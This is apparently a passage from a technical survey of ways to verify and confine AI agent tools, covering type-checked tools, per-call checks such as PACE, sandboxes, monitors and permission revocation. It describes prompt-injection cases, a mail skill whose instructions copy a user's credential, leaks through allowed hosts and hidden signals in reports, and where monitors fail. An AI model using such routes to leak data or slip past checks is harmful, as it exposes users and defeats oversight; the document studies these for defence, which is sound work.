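The trusted base includes Lean's compiler and its kernel, the small core that checks proofs. It also includes six small C files that make system calls, the Linux kernel, Git and three other programs, a set of web certificates, and the model provider's service. L3M also relies on its stored settings and record of grants, which ordinary agents can't edit, and on the person who writes the first grant. If that person gives one agent both private source code and access to any host, L3M will allow it. A grant can also include an unrestricted shell, and none of the arguments about confinement apply to an agent that has one.

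Even with these gaps, the type check is much stronger evidence than a manifest. An author whose tool exceeds its declared footprint can hide this in a manifest by leaving out a line, but would have to find a flaw in the compiler or the harness to get the tool past the type check.

### What the restrictions cost

Eisenach and colleagues compared L3M with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent works inside a container. Claude Code ran with all permission checks turned off. Each setup used the same model, Claude Opus 5, and had three attempts at each task. The second column gives the share of tasks solved in at least one attempt (pass@3). The last two columns are averages for successful attempts.

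| Setup | Pass@3 | Model calls | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 |
| L3M with a shell | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 |
| L3M without a shell or agent-written programs | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 |

The two middle rows are the most useful to compare because they differ only in the shell. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that L3M can do about two thirds of the shell's work without a shell. The share is lower when single attempts are counted, at just over half (18 successes without the shell and 34 with it).

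Agent-written programs made little difference. The success rate rose from 24.3 to 27.0 per cent, which is one extra task out of 37 and could easily be chance. Five of the 18 successful attempts without a shell used such programs, although the researchers had not adjusted the prompt to encourage their use.

The gap between Claude Code and L3M with a shell is harder to interpret. Eisenach and colleagues had not tuned L3M's prompts, tool descriptions or context handling, while Claude Code, a commercial product, has had all of these improved over time. Claude Code's shell could also reach the network, which L3M's standard shell can't. L3M used far more tokens than Claude Code for about the same number of model calls, with or without the shell, so the restrictions probably don't explain the extra tokens.

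Reviewing shell calls made no clear difference to the number of tasks solved, but it roughly doubled the number of model calls in successful attempts. In the end, the two models judged about 90 per cent of the shell calls safe, and only 2.4 per cent would have gone to a person.

### LACUNA: compiling each snippet before it runs

L3M checks a program when it becomes a tool, whereas *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks every piece of code that a model writes, just before it runs. A developer writes a Scala program and leaves gaps in it, each with an instruction in plain English and the type of value that belongs there. When the program reaches a gap, the model writes code to fill it. The compiler checks that code as if the developer had typed it there and returns any errors to the model so that it can try again.

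The compiler checks the whole snippet before any of it runs. In one example, an account balance is 100 and the model has to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a number. The model's code subtracts 50 but returns a sentence. A system that caught the error only at the last line would already have changed the balance. LACUNA refuses the whole snippet, so the balance stays at 100. This protects only against errors the compiler can find, and a snippet that compiles can still stop halfway if, say, a website is down.

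LACUNA can also limit a snippet's permissions with capture checking, an optional Scala feature. The snippet needs no manifest because it can use only the files, network connections and other capabilities that the developer made available at that gap. The compiler rejects code that would keep a capability for later use.

The same feature can protect confidential data in a way that L3M does not yet offer. A developer can put salary figures in a wrapper that accepts only functions without any capabilities. A snippet can then calculate an average from the figures, but it can't print them, save them or send them anywhere.

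Scala code can bypass these limits by looking up functions by name while running or by starting a separate program. Zhao and colleagues recommend using Scala's safe mode, which forbids both, and say that without it a snippet is ordinary untrusted code.

The refusal rate depends heavily on the model and the task. The compiler refused 8.6 per cent of the snippets from DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a research benchmark and 22.4 per cent on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. On telephone-support tasks, it refused 89 per cent of the snippets from a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so that model made little progress.

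DeepSeek's model solved 76.0 per cent of the 392 customer-service tasks with LACUNA and 90.0 per cent with ordinary tool calls. That gap of 14 percentage points is substantial, although Zhao and colleagues describe the two as "on par". Scala may account for some of the gap, since they suspect that models see less of it than Python in training.

In prompt-injection tests, attackers reached their goal in seven of 949 trials with one model and one of 949 with another. LACUNA limits what a misled model can reach, but it can't stop the model from misusing something it needs for the task. The compiler also doesn't check whether the code does the right job.

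### Declaration checks and static verification compared

| | Declaration check | Static verification |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | The manifest | The code, and sometimes type annotations or a proof |
| What a pass establishes | The tool's stated needs fit the rules | The code has a certain property every time it runs, if the checker is correct |
| Languages covered | Any | Only those that the checker supports, such as eBPF bytecode, Lean or Scala |
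| Remote servers | Works on whatever the server declares | Impossible unless the harness can get the code and confirm that the server runs it |
| Prose instructions | Can check a skill's list of tools | Can check attached code but not the effect of the text on a model |
| Cost to authors | Writing a manifest | Using a supported language, rewriting safe code that the checker refuses, or supplying a proof |
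| Repetition after a change | Needed when the manifest changes, but misses changes to the code alone | Needed whenever the code changes |

Remote servers and prose are the biggest gaps in static verification, because so many agent tools depend on one or the other. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) rates skills as only partly verifiable before use, and ordinary tools as verifiable only through their schemas, which describe a tool's inputs and outputs rather than its code.

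Repeating the check takes less computation if the author supplies the evidence. *Some Issues on Incremental Abstraction-Carrying Code* considers untrusted updates to programs that a consumer has already checked. In the method it builds on, the consumer can validate an author's certificate in a single pass instead of redoing the analysis. The author still has to produce a valid certificate for the new version.

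For now, static verification seems best suited to tools that agents write for themselves. The harness can require one language, the programs are usually short, and the model can respond to compiler errors. It is much less practical for the thousands of existing plugins in Python and JavaScript, whose authors would have to rewrite them in a language such as Lean. A harness that accepts both kinds could verify the programs its own agents write and use declarations and confinement for the rest.

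### When static verification is also an admission check

A check can be both static and an admission check, because "static" describes how a harness gets its evidence and "admission" describes when it makes its decision. When the Linux kernel loads an eBPF program, it examines the code without running it and decides whether the program may run at all. L3M does the same when it compiles an agent's program and decides whether to add it to the tool list. LACUNA's check is also static, but it usually covers a single action. It becomes an admission check if the snippet it examines defines a function that later snippets can call.

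A developer who runs a type checker on a laptop is doing static verification without admission control. A marketplace could run the checker and sign the result, but a harness that relied on the signature would be trusting the marketplace. With proof-carrying code, the harness can check the proof itself. It must then run exactly the code it checked. If it verifies a plugin's source code but downloads a compiled package from somewhere else, the result does not apply to the package.

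Some limits can't be checked when a tool loads because they depend on later facts, such as how much money the agent has already spent. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) therefore requires a new proof with every tool call. In its main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a trip. The contract limits travel spending to 2,000 euros and allows the agent to send a passport only to the consulate. Before each booking or message, the agent must prove that the call meets these terms, and a separate program checks the proof before carrying out the call. If a planted email asks the agent to send the passport elsewhere, the agent can't produce a valid proof for that call.

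The proofs rely on a description of what each tool does. If the booking tool charges a fee missing from its description, the family could spend more than 2,000 euros even if every proof is valid.

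## Checks that continue after a tool is admitted

Static verification can't cover a skill's written instructions, which can by themselves determine whether a tool leaks data. *PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes a mail skill whose code always calls `send_email(body)` and whose instructions tell the model how to write the body. An honest version has the model fill in a fixed template, while a malicious one has it copy a credential, such as a password, from the conversation. Both versions have the same code and interface, so a checker that examines only those must give them the same result.

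### When the evidence is the same for both skills

After admitting such a skill, the harness has to decide whether it can stop checking the mail that the skill sends. Li and colleagues prove that it can't if two conditions hold:

1. The evidence at admission leads to the same judgement about a safe version of the skill and a leaking one.
2. An attacker can create a situation in which the leaking version gives away more than the harness tolerates.

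An admission check that relies only on this judgement has to treat both versions alike. If it dropped the later checks, it would drop them for the leaking version too and would be unsound. To be sound, it must keep the later checks for both versions.

The harness may still admit both skills, because the theorem is only about dropping later checks. The theorem also doesn't apply when the evidence distinguishes the two versions, as it does for a reviewer who reads the instructions and notices the line about the credential. If the code filled in the template itself, the code alone could be enough to distinguish them.

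The theorem's practical importance depends on how often the first condition holds. For a checker that reads only code, the condition holds whenever a safe version and a leaking version have the same code. For one that reads the instructions, the attacker has to find a wording that changes what the model does without changing what the checker detects. That may not be very hard, since the automated checker SkillConsist missed many of the mismatches in its sample of skills. Li and colleagues add that the reviewer and the agent both read text written by the attacker, which may mislead the reviewer as well.

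### PACE's check on each call

PACE checks each call just before the tool runs. By then the harness has the exact arguments, the user's request and a record of what the agent has read, and it can still stop the call. The check has four steps:

1. **Propose.** PACE freezes the arguments so that nothing can change them after the check. It compares them with values from earlier in the session to work out where they came from, and uses a schema to list the call's effects.
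2. **Check.** A path check looks for a route from protected data, or from text that an attacker may have influenced, to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it chooses the cheapest place to cut it. A separate effect check compares each effect with permissions derived from the user's request, which text written by the model cannot widen.
3. **Enforce.** PACE allows, changes or blocks the call before the tool receives it.
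4. **Record.** PACE stores the outcome for use in later checks.

If the malicious mail skill puts a registered credential in a message, the path check can recognise it, even in several common encodings. The check can miss a credential that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces, but the effect check still limits who can receive the message.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models and compared it with published defences. Across 79 combinations of model and attack type, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62, tied for lowest in 14, and did worse than another defence in three. On AgentDojo, the most successful type of attack worked in 48 to 100 per cent of cases without a defence, depending on the model, and in 0 to 8.1 per cent with PACE. The weakest result in the main comparison was on a harder version of InjecAgent, where attacks on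 an OpenAI model succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time, down from 50.5 per cent. On the full benchmarks, PACE lowered agents' scores for useful work by at most 2.92 percentage points.

The researchers also searched for attacks tailored to the defence. These reached 21 of 30 targets without PACE and none with it. With only 30 targets, that result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11 per cent.

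### The tested version and the proven one

Li and colleagues prove the full guarantee for a stricter version than the one they tested. The proven version must keep the cut that the path check chose, and must recheck a call after changing it. The tested version may restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check accepts it. This removes the cut, so the proof about paths may no longer apply. The tested version may also apply certain repairs, listed in advance, without rechecking the result.

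A weaker guarantee covers the tested version. If PACE sees every call and its schemas and permissions are correct, an irreversible or outward-going effect beyond the user's authority can happen only through one of the listed repairs.

A separate experiment on 1,167 cases with one model shows why the researchers allowed restoration:

| Setup | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: useful work | AgentDyn: useful work |
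|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| Path check alone | 0% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Effect check alone | 0% | 64.6% | 36.7% |
| Full tested version | 0% | 67.2% | 33.3% |

The path check stopped the attacks on AgentDojo but also most of the legitimate work. The effect check stopped the same attacks while blocking much less legitimate work. The proven version can't restore blocked calls, so it would probably refuse a lot of legitimate work too. On these cases, even the tested version halved the useful work on AgentDyn, compared with a loss of three points or less on the full benchmarks.

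PACE's guarantees also exclude what a tool does internally during an approved call, so the harness still has to confine the exporter's process.

### Building the sandbox from the manifest

A harness can enforce much of a manifest by using it to build the tool's sandbox. For the exporter, the sandbox would contain `/projects/alder` as a read-only folder, allow connections only to `reports.example.com`, and cap memory at 300 MB. If the author left a host out of the manifest, the exporter can't reach it. The sandbox keeps the exporter within the declared limits that were accepted at admission.

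This division of work is older than AI agents. Sekar, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2003), in *Model-Carrying Code*, proposed that a program should come with a model of its behaviour, which here means a compact description of the operations it performs, their arguments and their order. The user then needs

behaviour(program) ⊆ behaviour(model) ⊆ behaviour(policy).

Before the program runs, a verifier searches the model of its behavior for anything that the user's policy forbids. This is practical because the model is much simpler than the program. It is harder to verify that the program follows the model, because the program's author may have supplied a false one. A monitor therefore watches the program's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and ends the program the first time it departs from the model.

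Sekar and colleagues tried this with a PDF viewer, a messaging program and a program that analyses web server logs. The verifier listed all of a program's conflicts with the policy at once, so the user could decide on them together instead of answering one prompt after another. For the log analyser, it reported that the program would create two directories and write certain files. The researchers allowed these actions, and the program ran successfully. Verification took milliseconds on a computer of the time.

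The models came from recordings of what the programs did during tests. Recording slowed a program by 40 to 200 per cent, but the developer needs to do it only before release. If the tests miss an unusual case, a harmless program may do something outside its model, and the monitor will stop it because the user can't tell an incomplete model from a deliberately false one.

The monitor would cause fewer such interruptions if it enforced the user's policy instead of the model. Sekar and colleagues prefer the model because it is usually stricter. Their example is a program that adds previews to image files and therefore needs permission to change them. If an attacker takes control of the program and tries to make it delete an image, the policy may allow the deletion, but the model probably won't.

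More recent systems use similar methods for agent tools. *AgentBound* (2025) has each MCP server declare the general capabilities it needs in a file called AgentManifest. Its AgentBox component limits the server to the resources the file allows. According to Aun and colleagues, it does this with a container that lasts the whole session. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, the defence Aun and colleagues tested against signed tools, can put its controls in the Linux kernel and reapply the policy at each call.

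*SkillGuard* checks the agent's tool calls instead. It translates each call into a standard capability, so the same manifest still works if the agent platform renames or changes a tool. Each permission can have constraints, a priority for resolving conflicts, and a message for a person to read.

| System | What the rules cover | Where the system enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| Model-carrying code | System calls, their arguments and their order | Between the program and the operating system |
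| AgentBound | The resources that an MCP server may use | Around the server's process |
| MCPGuard-Dynamic | Files, programs and network destinations | In the kernel, in its stronger settings |
| SkillGuard | The capabilities that a skill may use | At the agent's tool calls |

SkillGuard operates at the level of tool calls, so like PACE it can miss a connection that a running program opens on its own. L3M's tokens apply closer to the operation, but only to code that has passed L3M's checks.

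### When the exporter contacts another host

Suppose the exporter includes a library that sends crash reports to `crash.example.net`, a host the manifest doesn't list. The network filter allows only listed hosts, so it blocks the connection before any report is sent. The harness can then let the exporter continue without crash reporting, or stop it in case the omission is a sign of a more serious problem.

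The filter has to sit where a tool that sends data out can't bypass it. Aun and colleagues tested seven configurations of MCPGuard-Dynamic, three times each, with a tool that tried to send data directly to an unlisted host. The four configurations with kernel controls blocked every attempt, and the other three blocked none.

None of the seven stopped the leaks through an allowed host, which took two forms. One malicious tool, which used an outside service to extract text from scanned documents, kept documents from earlier calls and added them to its next request to that service. Another added files it was allowed to read but didn't need for the job. Aun and colleagues then generated 91 variants of their malicious tools. A list of allowed hosts stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's host, but none of the 20 that used an allowed one.

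Aun and colleagues don't consider this a bug in MCPGuard-Dynamic, because it restricts where a process may send data and isn't meant to control which data the process sends. An exporter could likewise hide an old confidential report inside a new one and send both to `reports.example.com`. The risk is greater if the allowed host is a public file-sharing service, where an attacker can open an account and collect the data.

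Their own method, germline execution, gives the tool less data to leak. It starts from a process that has never held user data. For each call, it copies that process and gives each copy only the documents that its destination may see. Suppose a call includes an invoice and a salary sheet, and the text-recognition service may see only the invoice. One copy receives the invoice and may contact the service. A second copy receives both documents and returns a result to the agent, but the system never delivers that copy's requests to the service. The system then discards both copies.

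Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than restarting the tool for each call. Somebody still has to label the documents and decide which labels each host may receive. If that person marks a salary sheet as suitable for a service, germline execution will let the tool send it there.

### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out a general limit on monitors that watch a program run and stop it when its next step would break a policy. A monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if:

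1. The policy judges each run on its own, without reference to what might have happened in another run.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can repair it.
3. Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. "The exporter contacts no host except `reports.example.com`" is one, because a single attempt to connect to any other host permanently violates it.

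"The report reveals nothing about salaries" fails the first condition. Suppose the exporter adds an extra space to the report whenever the average salary is above 50,000. A monitor would see an ordinary report with or without the space. To find out whether the space reveals anything about salaries, somebody has to know whether the exporter would have sent the same report in another run with different salaries. Li and colleagues therefore don't claim that PACE keeps secrets in this full sense.

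A monitor can enforce a stricter rule in place of the one it can't enforce. Schneider's example is a ban on sending anything after reading a file. To enforce this ban, the monitor only needs to remember whether the program has read a file. Under this rule, the exporter could never send a project report.

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested two controls that restrict what an agent may send after it reads sensitive data. Both stopped unwanted copies but also refused an unrelated note and a legitimate copy to a private destination.

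A compiler can examine every run that a program might have, so Schneider's limit doesn't cover it. LACUNA's compiler can therefore keep salary figures away from code that could send them, although a monitor can't recognise every leak. Germline execution avoids the limit differently, by controlling what data each copy receives.

Schneider's three conditions are necessary but not always sufficient, because the monitor must also be able to stop the violation. It can't guarantee that a tool will respond within ten seconds, since it can't stop time from passing. It also can't make an exporter finish a good export, although it can refuse a bad one.

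*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) applies this kind of monitoring to agents that test websites for security flaws. In its example, the operator allows up to 10,000 read-only requests to subdomains of `example.com`. When an approved page redirects the agent to `admin.example-corp.com`, the monitor blocks the next request because that host is out of scope. It would do so whether the model made a mistake or followed a planted instruction.

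David and colleagues prove that their monitor keeps an agent within these rules whatever the model does, and they used Lean to check the core of the proof. The proof assumes that the monitor receives an accurate description of every relevant effect before it happens. A filter in the kernel can see the destination of encrypted web traffic but not whether a request reads a page or changes one, so the monitor has to examine the request before encryption. The proof also does not cover information hidden inside an allowed message, such as in an extra space.

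### Checking each version or each effect

*Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) considers software that a language model may rewrite often, such as the driver an operating system uses to control a disk. It proposes that the generated code should only suggest effects. A separate program, the mediator, would carry out each effect that matches a specification that people maintain.

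In their example, the operating system instructs the driver to write data to disk blocks 100 to 107, but the driver's proposed write starts at block 200. Block 200 is a valid address and the data comes from the right place, so the write would pass a permission check. The mediator compares the proposed write with the original request and rejects it because the block numbers differ, before anything reaches the disk. A similar check on the exporter could catch it sending last month's report when the user had asked for this month's, even if the folder and host were correct.

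Hu and colleagues sort existing methods by when they check and what they check:

| When the check happens | Is the effect allowed? | Is it the right effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Before a version runs | Fixed lists of permissions, the eBPF verifier | Proofs and tests against a specification |
| At each effect | Sandboxes and other permission controls | The mediator |

The two rows require different work. Before admitting a new version, the harness has to obtain evidence about that version and make sure the evidence belongs to the code it will run. If the evidence is a proof, each version may need a new one. With a mediator, none of this repeats when the code changes, because the specification stays the same. But the mediator adds a little work to every effect, and somebody has to write the specification and keep it correct.

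Hu and colleagues haven't built their system, so they have no measurements. They acknowledge the mediator could become large and that handling effects one at a time could cause delays. The mediator may also have to reject proposals because the situation changed while the code was planning. They don't claim the mediator would have a smaller trusted base than verification.

Simple permission checks can be very fast. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, copying a file through an MCP server took 2.28 milliseconds without a check, and an access list added 0.03 to 0.10 milliseconds. A more elaborate policy that tracks chains of calls added about 7 to 8 milliseconds, more than three times the original duration. That policy ran inside the server, so its overhead isn't strictly comparable to the access list's.

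A monitor adds more overhead when it has to examine smaller steps. Schneider notes that a monitor that reacts to every change in a program's state would have to act at every machine instruction. Monitoring file operations adds much less overhead because they already pass through the operating system.

The mediator also needs effects that it can understand. Hu and colleagues give six conditions, which would mean the following for the exporter:

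| Condition | What the exporter's mediator would need |
|---|---|
| Legibility | To recognise from a single request that the exporter is uploading a report |
| Observable inputs | The user's request, including which report to send and where |
| Correlation | To know which requests belong to the same upload and their order |
| Completeness | Control of every route by which the exporter can cause an outside effect |
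| Known outcomes | A full list of possible results, such as success, refusal or a partial upload |
| Explicit durability | Separate confirmation that the service has stored the report permanently |

A mediator that sees only network packets would fail the first two. It would have to work out from the packets which action the exporter was performing, and it would have no access to the user's request. It is better to put the mediator where the exporter submits a complete request, such as "send this report to this host".

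For a tool that changes every week, checks on each effect seem better than verification because they continue to apply without a new proof. Verification can be worthwhile for a stable tool because it catches errors before a job starts. Hu and colleagues also think verified code would make fewer bad proposals, so the mediator would interrupt it less often.

### Withdrawing a permission

A user may also want to withdraw a permission even though the tool hasn't changed. Removing the exporter from the tool list stops the model from making new calls to it, but work may already be under way. Zhou and Zhang describe several ways in which an old approval can continue to have effects, including queued messages, retries, cached results and agents that carry on with delegated work. For the exporter, the harness would have to deal with the following:

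| What may remain | What the harness should do |
|---|---|
| A report waiting in a queue | Check the permission again just before sending it |
| An export in progress | Stop the process or block its network access |
| An automatic retry | Cancel it |
| Another agent working for the exporter's agent | Withdraw the permission it received for this job |
| Cached project files | Delete the copies that the harness controls |
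| A password or access token held by the exporter | Ask the service that issued it to cancel it |

PACE handles the first case with two counters. One changes when the record of data and actions changes, and the other when permissions or rules change. PACE reads both at the start of a check and again before sending the call. If the user has withdrawn the permission in between, the second counter will have changed and PACE cancels the call. The tested version does this only within one process. If several copies of a harness can use the same permission, they need a shared record, as they do for a shared budget.

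Revocation is harder when several people or agents have given the same agent access. If a finance agent and a project agent both use a formatting agent, withdrawing the finance agent's permission shouldn't cut off the project agent. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that records each delegation as a link in a graph. VERA removes the withdrawn link but leaves the formatting agent available as long as another independent chain of permission leads to it.

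Zhou and Zhang also point out that when a reply is missing, it can be unclear whether the message arrived. If the connection fails just as the user withdraws permission, the harness may be unable to determine whether the service received the report. PACE keeps a record of the call in this case because the call may have taken effect. If the record were deleted, the harness would have no basis for warning the user.

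### Effects that cannot be undone

ContractGuard's runtime comparison happens too late to prevent an irreversible effect. Hu and colleagues check a proposal before the mediator carries out its effect, so a rejected proposal changes nothing outside the system.

Even a check before every effect can miss harm that its rules don't cover. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the mediator would enforce a mistaken specification. If the specification names the wrong recipient, the mediator lets the report go to that recipient.

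Later detection can still limit the damage. If somebody notices that the exporter has been adding one salary figure to each weekly report, the harness can withdraw its permission before the next report goes out. If the exporter leaked a password, the owner can replace it and make the stolen copy useless, but salary figures that have already been sent can't be replaced this way, and whoever received them can keep them.
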